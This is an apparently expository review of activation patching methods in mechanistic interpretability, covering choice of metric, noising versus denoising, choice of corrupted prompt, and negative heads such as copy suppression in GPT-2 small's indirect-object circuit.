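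The test was also much stricter for harmful heads than for helpful ones. If every prompt had started at exactly 3%, a helpful head would have reached the upper threshold by adding about 0.8 to the logit, while a harmful head would have had to subtract about 2.3.

Two variations support this explanation. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, the indirect object kept a probability of 0.13, which had more room to fall, and probability detected both negative heads. When they instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the indirect object's probability dropped to 0.0005, and probability detected neither head, but logit difference still detected them. The choice of measure made little difference for most of the circuit. When they changed the second name, both measures detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads.

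The floor at zero probability is a problem for denoising, which starts from a run where the right answer is improbable. Noising starts from the clean run, so it can run into the ceiling at 100% instead. If the model already assigns "Mary" a probability of 99%, corrupting a harmful head can add at most one percentage point.

### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference can give a false positive in denoising. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely disrupts the model and flattens its output lowers the wrong name's log probability and raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda note that probability and log probability avoid this false positive.

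A patch that breaks the model can still get a large recovery score if the score is based on the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that all tokens get the same logit. The logit difference is now 0, halfway between the two runs, so the recovery score is 0.5. But if the two names held nearly all the probability before the patch, Mary's probability has fallen from about 5% to 0.002%.

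The logit difference also ignores tokens outside the chosen pair. If the logits of "Mary", "John" and "the" are 10, 7 and 5, and other tokens are negligible, "Mary" has a probability of 95%. Raising the logit of "the" to 15 reduces this to 0.7%, and the model would now write "the". The score would show no effect, because the difference between "Mary" and "John" is still 3.

Both faults are easy to check for, because the experiment has already produced the logits that contain the missing information. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers separately alongside the logit difference. Readers can therefore see whether the logit difference rose only because the corrupted answer became less likely.

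In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) study rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They count a patch as flipping the answer only if "dog" and "cat" together still have at least 30% of the probability. Under this condition, patching in a random vector of matched size as a control flipped only about 2% of the answers. They don't apply the condition to the recovery score they also report, so that score could still rise after a destructive patch.

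Another remedy is to change the competitor. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) subtract the highest logit among all the other tokens instead of the logit of a fixed wrong answer. This margin is positive exactly when the model would choose the right token, so it turns negative if the model suddenly prefers "the". However, the competitor may differ between runs, which makes it harder to say which tokens a component distinguishes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, a 2025 study of multiple-choice questions, compares the change in the correct option's logit with the average change over all four options and also records whether the correct option ranks first.

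### Whole distributions and right answers

KL divergence avoids both problems, because a badly damaged output distribution is far from the clean one regardless of what happens to the two names. But it also counts changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a" when both are unlikely predictions.

The main advocates of KL divergence were searching for whole circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers it because an algorithm that maximises a task measure can find a circuit that does the task better than the full model, and such a circuit does not describe the model accurately. KL divergence penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

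Logit difference can serve the same purpose if we measure how far it is from the full model's value in either direction. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines one measure that scores circuits higher when their logit difference is higher and another that scores them higher when it is closer to the full model's.

KL divergence has further drawbacks for ranking single components. In noising, it starts at its minimum of 0, so corrupting a helpful head and corrupting a harmful one both produce positive scores. The simplest form of attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate all patching effects at once, also fails with KL divergence. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so every component would get an estimate of 0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) therefore uses task measures. Wu, Tonin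 and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also report numerical problems, because the divergence becomes infinite if the computer rounds a token's patched probability down to zero when its clean probability is above zero.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret but the worst for giving partial credit. If ten heads each supply a tenth of the change needed to flip an answer, patching any one of them may flip no answers, or the head that pushes the model over the threshold may get all the credit. Accuracy can also make an incomplete effect look nearly complete. Thavarasa and Sukumar patched ten heads together in Gemma-3-12B, which recovered 0.58 of the logit-difference gap but flipped 91% of the answers.

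Accuracy makes more sense for confirming a finished circuit, when we want to know whether the model can still do the task, but it may need a second metric alongside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests whether the correct token outranks a fixed set of alternatives, and adds KL divergence because a circuit can choose the right token without reproducing the rest of the model's output.

### Using logits and probabilities together

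Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) argue in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* for reporting both logits and probabilities. They patched models that answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and plotted the logit and the probability of each letter. Logits can show that a component pushes a letter below the average token, which is hard to see in probabilities because the letter's probability and the average token's are both close to 0. Logits also show what each component adds, if one ignores the final rescaling.

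Probabilities have three advantages in their account. They show how an answer compares with the whole vocabulary, which affects what the model will write. They put models with different logit scales on one scale from 0 to 1. They also distinguish a rise in one letter's logit from a rise in all logits. The third is an advantage only over single logits. The first is also an advantage over logit difference, which is why a second measure remains useful.

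Computing an extra measure takes far less time than running the model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures and, where they disagree, trusting logit difference most. Logit difference is still the best default for ranking components, with each answer's log probability reported separately to expose damage.

Logit difference is also the standard choice in recent comparisons of methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses it to report results. Mueller and colleagues adopt it on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, but note that no choice is perfect and that the measure helps define the task. In IOI, for example, scoring "Mary" against "John" tests how the model distinguishes the two names, while scoring "Mary" against the whole vocabulary also tests how it predicts that a name should come next.

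Some tasks have many right answers. For example, any plural verb can follow "The books on the table". Wu and colleagues subtract the total probability of the wrong verbs from the total probability of the right ones. They also describe an alternative, adding up the logits in each set, which gives a rare verb as much weight as a common one. Total probability gives more weight to the verbs that the model is likely to use, but it is again limited to values between 0 and 1.

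### Answers of several tokens

Names in the IOI task are single tokens by design, but most answers of practical interest are longer. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) states that almost all work in the field still dealt with single-token outputs.

The simplest extension is to score only the first token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for country names, following the original versions of its tasks. This method fails if both answers start with the same token. For example, a model that writes numbers digit by digit begins both 40 and 45 with "4", so the logit difference at that position is 0 in every run.

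Niu and colleagues, whose models read numbers from bar charts, score the complete answer. They add up the log probability of each answer token given the ones before it, which gives the log probability of the whole answer. They then subtract the same sum for the other chart's answer and use the resulting margin in place of the logit difference. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses the same kind of margin and includes the token that ends the text. Without that token, the score for "4" would include the probability of every continuation that starts with 4, such as "45".

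For single-token answers, this margin is identical to the logit difference. For longer answers, it behaves like a logit difference only at the first token where the answers differ. The context before that token is the same for both answers, so the normalizing term over the whole vocabulary cancels. After that token, the contexts differ and the terms no longer cancel, so the scores for later tokens behave like ordinary log probabilities. They respond to tokens outside the two answers, and they change little once the model is nearly certain of the correct continuation. A patch that makes the model less certain at every step can also lower the log probability of a long answer more than that of a short one.

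Sun instead extends KL divergence to several tokens, in two versions. One compares the distributions at each position, given the correct earlier tokens, and adds up the results. The other compares the distributions over entire answers, which requires averaging over everything the unpatched model might have written at the earlier positions. That average is hard to compute for long answers, so Sun uses the position-by-position version to study addition in Gemma-2-2b. This version can't show how an early mistake changes the rest of the answer, because it compares the distributions at each position as if all the earlier tokens were correct.

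## How do the patching direction and the corrupted prompt change the ranking?

Denoising and noising swap the same two outputs of a component, but the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt in denoising and on the clean prompt in noising. A component's effect can therefore depend on the patching direction. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, the same head ranked first of 144 under noising and 133rd under denoising. The corrupted prompt also affects the ranking because it determines which components' outputs differ between the two runs.

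### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain how the directions differ with two invented circuits. Each has three components, A, B and C, and only C is connected to the output. In the AND circuit, C is active only if A and B both have their clean values. In the OR circuit, one clean value is enough. In the table, the output is 1 if C is active and 0 if it isn't. The table also includes a third circuit, in which A and B each contribute half of the output.

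| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run (A and B corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clean, B corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A corrupted, B clean | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean run (A and B clean) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction (noising minus denoising) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, restoring A (denoising) does nothing while B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run (noising) destroys the whole output. In the OR circuit, restoring A recovers the whole output, and corrupting A does nothing because B is still clean. B gets the same scores as A. Denoising one component at a time therefore misses both inputs of an AND gate, and noising one at a time misses both inputs of an OR gate. The direction makes no difference only when the contributions are additive.

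Heimersheim and Nanda expect real transformers to have AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where parallel heads can replace each other.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections of a circuit by running search algorithms on GPT-2 small in both patching directions. They assigned a connection to an AND gate if only the noising search found it, to an OR gate if only the denoising search found it, and to an "ADDER" gate if both did. They checked these labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The AND gates typically joined heads with different functions,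 while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function.

These labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising list and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by making both lists the same length, but some connections near the cut-off could still get the wrong label.

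OR gates also make search results depend on the order of testing. A search that removes components one at a time can remove whichever of A and B it tests first without any loss, but then has to keep the other. Chen and colleagues found that circuits found by noising alone varied more between random seeds than circuits found by combining both directions.

### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

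Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, but the same comparison works for any of them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive it from four runs. Let Y(rest, component) be the output measure, with the rest of the model and the component each either clean or corrupted. Then:

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

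Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third, so

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

This holds exactly for every component and every output measure. "The rest" means whatever reaches the later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, that is the residual stream entering its layer plus the outputs of the other heads there. The interaction is positive when the component contributes more to the answer with the rest clean, and negative when it contributes less.

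Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Denoising a head raises it from −2 to 1, an effect of 3, and noising the head lowers it from 4 to 2.5, an effect of 1.5. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 2.5 − 2 = −1.5. Dividing by the gap of 6 between the two runs gives a recovery score of 0.5, a lost share of 0.25, and an interaction of −0.25, which equals the lost share minus the recovery score.

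The noised run is also a corrupted run in which everything except the head has been restored. The noising effect is therefore the part of the gap that the rest of the model can't close. If other heads can supply the same information, this effect is small, even if the head could close most of the gap alone.

"Natural indirect effect" can refer to the effect of either noising or denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for noising, while Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, whose version corresponds to denoising. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also measures denoising, but uses the name "causal indirect effect" for the gain in the right answer's probability when a head's average clean output is patched into a corrupted run.

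### Why the size of the interaction varies

A product is the simplest interaction. If the output is x times y, and changing the prompt raises x by 2 through the component and y by 3 through the rest of the model, the interaction is 2 × 3 = 6, whatever the starting values. Halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter of its size. Such products occur throughout a transformer because an attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors.

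Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks:

interaction = δ_M · H δ_B

δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the rest of the residual stream at the same point. H contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. They describe curvature, which is how fast the slope changes.

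Inserting the component's output from the other prompt shifts the stream by δ_M in both patching directions. The effect on the output measure depends on the measure's slope, which can differ between the clean and corrupted surroundings. If the surroundings are close together, the slope can differ only slightly. The size of the interaction is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the largest curvature in the region.

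If the later layers are affine, meaning that they compute a constant plus a weighted sum of their inputs, the slope is the same everywhere and the interaction is zero at any distance. Attention, the MLP neurons and the final rescaling make a real transformer nonlinear, but it can still be nearly affine over short distances.

To test the effect of distance, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of each of six heads in the IOI circuit from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also examined 129 small transformers that the compiler Tracr built from written programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. Researchers use such networks to test circuit-finding methods because the right answer is known, but a method that does well on them may never have been tested on interactions.

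The formula may also explain an older finding by Vig and colleagues that the direct and indirect effects of changing a word's gender nearly added up to the total effect. They called this surprising in a nonlinear model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the edit changed only one pronoun, from "she" to "he", so the activations changed little.

### How well the two rankings agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in both patching directions and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, and the corrupted prompt replaces 45 with 01.

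| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

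They attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the best evidence for this, because only the corruption differs between them. The greater-than task fits this explanation less well. Its clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the last digits of one year, yet the rankings agree no better than they do for IOI when the corrupted prompt has three new names.

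Symmetry could account for part of the pattern. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts also swaps the right and wrong answers, and it turns an AND gate into an OR gate, because changing one input is now enough to produce the new "clean" output. The interaction keeps its size but changes sign. In a set of prompts that contains every pair in both orders, the interactions therefore cancel, and each head's mean noising effect equals its mean denoising effect, however large the interactions are on single pairs. Swapping names in IOI prompts or exchanging singular and plural can produce such a set, because the result is another valid prompt of the same kind, but replacing the year's ending with 01 or all three names with unrelated ones can't. A high correlation on symmetric prompts is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small, and the average absolute interaction would be a better test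 because opposite signs don't cancel in it.

### Which heads change places

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report both scores for all 26 heads of the IOI circuit. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows some of these heads, with their effects in logits and their ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank | Interaction |
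|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 8 | 0.991 | 3 | 0.794 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
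| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |

The corrupted prompt explains most of these differences. It contains neither "Mary" nor "John", but the measure is still Mary's logit minus John's. The clean output of name mover 9.9 contains "Mary", so inserting it raises Mary's logit directly. The clean output of a duplicate token head contains only the signal that a name is repeated. Later heads can use this signal to change where the name movers attend, but this hardly changes the logit difference when neither name is in the prompt. The repeat signal and the names form an AND gate. In the clean run both names are present, so corrupting the signal lets the name movers attend to "John".

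The name movers change rank for a different reason. In the clean run, several heads write "Mary", and some later heads change their output when an earlier one fails (self-repair). Corrupting 9.9 therefore lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Corrupting 9.6 even raises it, so under noising 9.6 ranks among the heads that work against the right answer, although it copies the correct name.

Each patching direction alone misses some of the circuit's 26 heads. The top 26 heads in the denoising ranking include 14 of them, and the top 26 in the noising ranking include 19. Together, the two lists include 23. The other three, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, have negative scores in both directions, so they could only appear if heads were ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

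This comparison somewhat favours noising. Wang and colleagues found the circuit partly by ablating components in the clean run using prompts with three unrelated names, so noising with such prompts is close to their own method. Both rankings also average over prompts, although for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

Neither direction finds all the important heads, so it is best to measure both, which takes two patched runs per head instead of one. Computing the interaction then takes no further runs, because both directions use the same clean and corrupted runs.

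### Do the directions test sufficiency and necessity?

Denoising is usually read as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, lists the two directions under these names. The labels fit simple logic gates, where either input of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and either input of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. In a transformer, both labels need qualifying.

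A denoising patch that has no effect is especially easy to misread, because the patched component may still matter. For example, restoring one input of an AND gate does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Head 3.0 is a real example of a component that matters despite a failed patch. Its denoising effect is 0.000 logits, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the metric by 0.544. These cases contradict the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

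Researchers can also conclude too much from a successful denoising patch. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

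Noising finds every part of this circuit (the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron). Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring it alone brings back "Prize". But the neuron's clean activation depends on the head and both words, so it already contains the information they supply. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore interpret a successful denoising patch as finding a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the needed information passes. Such a patch shows that one activation is sufficient in that corrupted run, but not that the component could do the task without the earlier ones.

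Whether a component is necessary also depends on the rest of the model. In the clean run, name mover 9.9 is barely necessary, although it can add more to the logit difference than any other head. A low noising score can therefore mean either that a component does nothing or that other components can replace it. A high denoising score rules out the first explanation.

The two tests can also rank different layers highest. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, on a multiplication task. Ablating head 2 did the most damage in the first layer, about five times as much as ablating any other head in any layer, but patching head 2 restored the most in a different layer. Heads 0 and 1 had their largest effects at layers 12 and 13 in both tests. The ablation may also have used a different replacement value from the patching,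 so this comparison is less controlled than one between noising and denoising.

For sets of heads, necessity and sufficiency can differ even more. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* ranked the heads of several vision-language models by recovery score and then tested the top heads as a group. A group of about 1% of the language model's heads or fewer was strongly necessary for describing where objects are. But when all heads outside the top group were ablated, sufficiency exceeded 0.5 only if the group contained 71% to 100% of the heads. The heads outside the small group probably include many that do general work needed in both runs, which patching can't detect.

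An activation that repairs a behaviour in one prompt may fail to produce it in another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested this on questions about adding and subtracting times, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zeroing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875. Restoring the most important head's clean output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablation, so that output seemed to carry essential information.

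Patching this head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. An activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the patch had changed the prompt's general context rather than replacing subtraction with addition. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the study's 15 combinations of model and task, so other heads may still carry an operation from one prompt to another. But calling a head "sufficient" shouldn't imply that it does this unless someone has tested it.

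Stating what was restored or removed, and in which run, is more precise. For example, "Restoring this head recovers 40% of the gap on prompts with three unrelated names" describes only what the experiment measured.

### Random noise as the corruption

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, with replacing a word with a similar one. For IOI, they applied each method to the second mention of the subject. Using logit difference as the measure, they found heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 helpful with both methods. With noise, they also found the duplicate token head 3.0 helpful.

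With noise, head 0.10 counted as harmful under both probability and KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had identified it as a duplicate token head that helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention from the second mention of the subject to the first had largely disappeared in the noised run. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly.

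Noise also changed the name movers' behavior, cutting their average attention to the indirect object from 0.58 to 0.26, close to their 0.21 on the first mention of the subject. Replacing the second name kept their usual attention pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 1.04 of the gap after a name replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Part of the gap under noise may therefore come from general disruption, which restoring the right heads can't undo.

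Noise can make a peak more or less pronounced than word replacement does, depending on the task. In factual recall, noise made the peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. In addition and subtraction with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, word replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever a suitable substitute exists, because the model then processes ordinary text in both runs. They tested only denoising, so their results don't show how noise affects rankings when patching in the other direction.

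Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that corrupting prompts with noise had been little used recently, partly because the method's success depends heavily on how much noise is added. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves little for patching to restore.

### Which words to corrupt

Even when the corrupted prompt uses ordinary words, patching can pick out almost entirely different heads depending on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda compared two versions of the IOI corruption, again using denoising and measuring logit difference.

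| Corrupted prompt | Helpful heads detected | Harmful heads detected |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the subject changed to the other name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First mention of the subject and the indirect object changed to unrelated names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

With the first corruption, both names remain in the prompt and only the repeated one changes. Restoring the signal about which name is repeated can redirect the name movers from "John" to "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads and an induction head rank high. With the second corruption, "Mary" no longer appears in the prompt. Only the three name movers can restore it, because only their clean outputs contain the name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' denoising ranking with three unrelated names has the same three heads at the top and the same two harmful heads at the bottom.

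A third option is to swap the two names everywhere, which turns "John and Mary … John" into "Mary and John … Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda note that this changes which name is the indirect object but not the indirect object's position. The repeated name still comes first, so a head that encodes only the position of the repeated name has nearly the same output in both runs, and patching can't detect it in either direction.

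This may explain an apparent conflict between two results. Zhang and Nanda detected induction head 5.5 when they changed only the second mention of the subject. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising with swapped names left all four induction heads, including 5.5, outside the top 26. Swapping the names throughout the prompt kept the repeat in the same position, and the induction heads had little to contribute. With three unrelated names, noising ranks 5.5 second, so for this head the corrupted prompt affects the ranking as much as the patching direction does.

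Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small edits to the prompt to find out what each component does. A small edit leaves more of the inputs to an AND gate intact, so restoring one component is more likely to have a visible effect. It also makes noising more selective, because fewer components change. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, for example, replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" would show which component depends on which word. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to respond to.

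*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task under study, and uses two kinds of corruption for multiple-choice questions. One changes the letter attached to the correct option, and the other changes the option's content. A head that matters for only one of these changes may be choosing the answer or finding its letter. A single corruption that changed both at once could not distinguish these roles.

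## When is a component's score negative, and does that make it harmful?

A negative score usually means a component's clean output moves the model away from the right answer. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have large negative scores on the IOI task in both patching directions, yet 10.7 improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. A score can also be negative because the component offsets what others do, because of how the researcher corrupted the prompt, or because of chance variation between prompts.

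### Which sign means "harmful"?

Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Restoring one head's clean output in the corrupted run lowers the difference to −3, and corrupting that head in the clean run raises it to 5. Both results show that the head's clean output reduces the model's preference for the right answer, but papers report them with different signs.

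| Reported quantity | Calculation | Value for this head |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | −3 − (−2) | −1 |
| Recovery score | −1 / 6 | −0.17 |
| Noising effect (clean minus patched) | 4 − 5 | −1 |
| Change caused by noising (patched minus clean) | 5 − 4 | +1 |
| Noised run on the recovery scale | (5 + 2) / 6 | 1.17 |

Wang and colleagues plot the change caused by patching, so their name movers have negative values and their negative name movers have positive ones. Studies of ordinary text often measure the loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token. A rise in loss after ablation means the component was useful.

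The meaning of a negative score also depends on the measure. With the logit difference, the component may be lowering Mary's logit or raising John's. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 both get negative scores, but head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to, usually "Mary", while head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and raises John's logit. With KL divergence, a negative denoising score means only that the patch moved the output further from the clean distribution. Negative components are hard to detect with accuracy in denoising, because the corrupted run's accuracy is already near zero and can barely fall. Probability has a similar lower limit.

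If a denoising patch has a negative score by log probability and a positive one by logit difference, it has probably damaged the model as a whole.

### What heads 10.7 and 11.10 do

Wang and colleagues found the two negative name movers in the same experiment as the name movers. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. The logit difference fell sharply for the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) but rose for the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10). They guessed that these two negative heads help the model hedge, because the training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

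McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what 10.7 does on ordinary text. They describe three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and" as an example:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
2. At the last token, head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love", because the model is now predicting that word.
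3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's benefit depends on how often the copied word is wrong. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 60%, "war" 20% and all other words 20%, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2. The probability of "love" falls to 17% and that of "war" rises to 42%. The loss falls by 0.73 if "war" comes next and rises by 1.27 if "love" does. The head therefore lowers the average loss whenever the copied word is right less than about 37% of the time in such contexts. A model that gives the word 60% in those contexts is overconfident, and the head corrects some of that overconfidence.

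In the IOI task, the model copies "Mary", which is always the correct answer. The prompts therefore include only cases in which copy suppression makes the prediction worse. Even then, the two heads don't lower the logit for "Mary" enough to change the model's top prediction.

### Evidence for copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues first looked at text on which ablating head 10.7 increased the loss. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, an earlier word was among the model's top ten predictions, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowered the logit of a third "Adobe", and the next word was "passwords".

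They then examined the head's weights, which don't depend on a choice of prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how every logit would change if the head attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same word. The match was much weaker when they replaced the vector that represents a prediction of the word with the word's input vector, so the head isn't simply matching identical words.

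To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They compared the result with replacing the head's whole direct contribution by its average:

effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence after removing everything else) / (KL divergence after ablating the direct contribution)

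The result was 76.9% on average, and 88.1% on the 1% of completions where ablating the head changed the output most. This is strong evidence about what the head mainly does in GPT-2 small, but the account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. The head's queries also depend on information other than which word the model is predicting.

The behaviour also occurs with tokens other than names. When McDougall and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens twice, head 10.7 suppressed predictions of the repeated tokens more than any other head. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most in the attention test were among the three most negative heads on the IOI task. The Pythia models show weaker copy suppression.

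It is less clear why training produces such heads. One theory is that they reduce overconfidence. Measured by its direct contribution, head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. A second theory is that these heads suppress crude copying by earlier layers, which could reduce overconfidence as a side effect. A third is that they counteract a bias towards repeating the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. That can't be the whole explanation, because negative heads also occur in models with separate matrices.

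The same mechanism can have a positive score on another task. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, looks at models given prompts that contradict facts they learned in training. Some heads promote the true answer, and the study attributes this effect to general copy suppression. Suppressing the word in the prompt helps if the researcher counts the true answer as correct, but the same heads count as harmful if the researcher scores the model on following the prompt.

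Even within the IOI task, a head that suppresses a name can help. Wang and colleagues report that backup head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and suppresses that name. Its average effect on the logit difference is positive in both patching directions.

### When the sign depends on other heads

If head 10.7 responds to a prediction of "Mary", its effect should shrink when the heads that produce that prediction are ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating some heads in the clean run and measuring the noising effects of others. They took the replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names.

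| Head | Effect in the intact model | Heads ablated first | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −1.25 | Three name movers | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | Three name movers | +0.24 |
| 10.7 | −1.25 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.62 |
| 11.10 | −0.83 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.41 |

The results for 8.6 fit the copy suppression account well. This head steers the name movers towards "Mary", so without it the model predicts "Mary" less strongly and the negative name movers have less to suppress. Ablating any of the other three S-inhibition heads also made both negative name movers less harmful.

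Copy suppression does not as easily explain why head 10.7's score becomes positive when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues had seen the same reversal and called its mechanism unclear. The head may then suppress "John" more than "Mary", which would raise the logit difference.

None of the three most negative heads in the circuit keeps its negative score in all of these tests, as a head would if it lowered Mary's logit regardless of what other heads did. These three are better described as counterbalancing other heads. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that do something similar.

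Counterbalancing can also give a negative score to a head that promotes the right answer, such as name mover 9.6 under noising. When an earlier head fails to copy the name, copy suppression heads have less copying to suppress, and backup heads may start copying the name too. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation. If the later heads compensate for more than the ablated head contributed, its noising effect becomes negative. So when the two patching directions give a component opposite signs, there is reason to check what it writes before calling it harmful.

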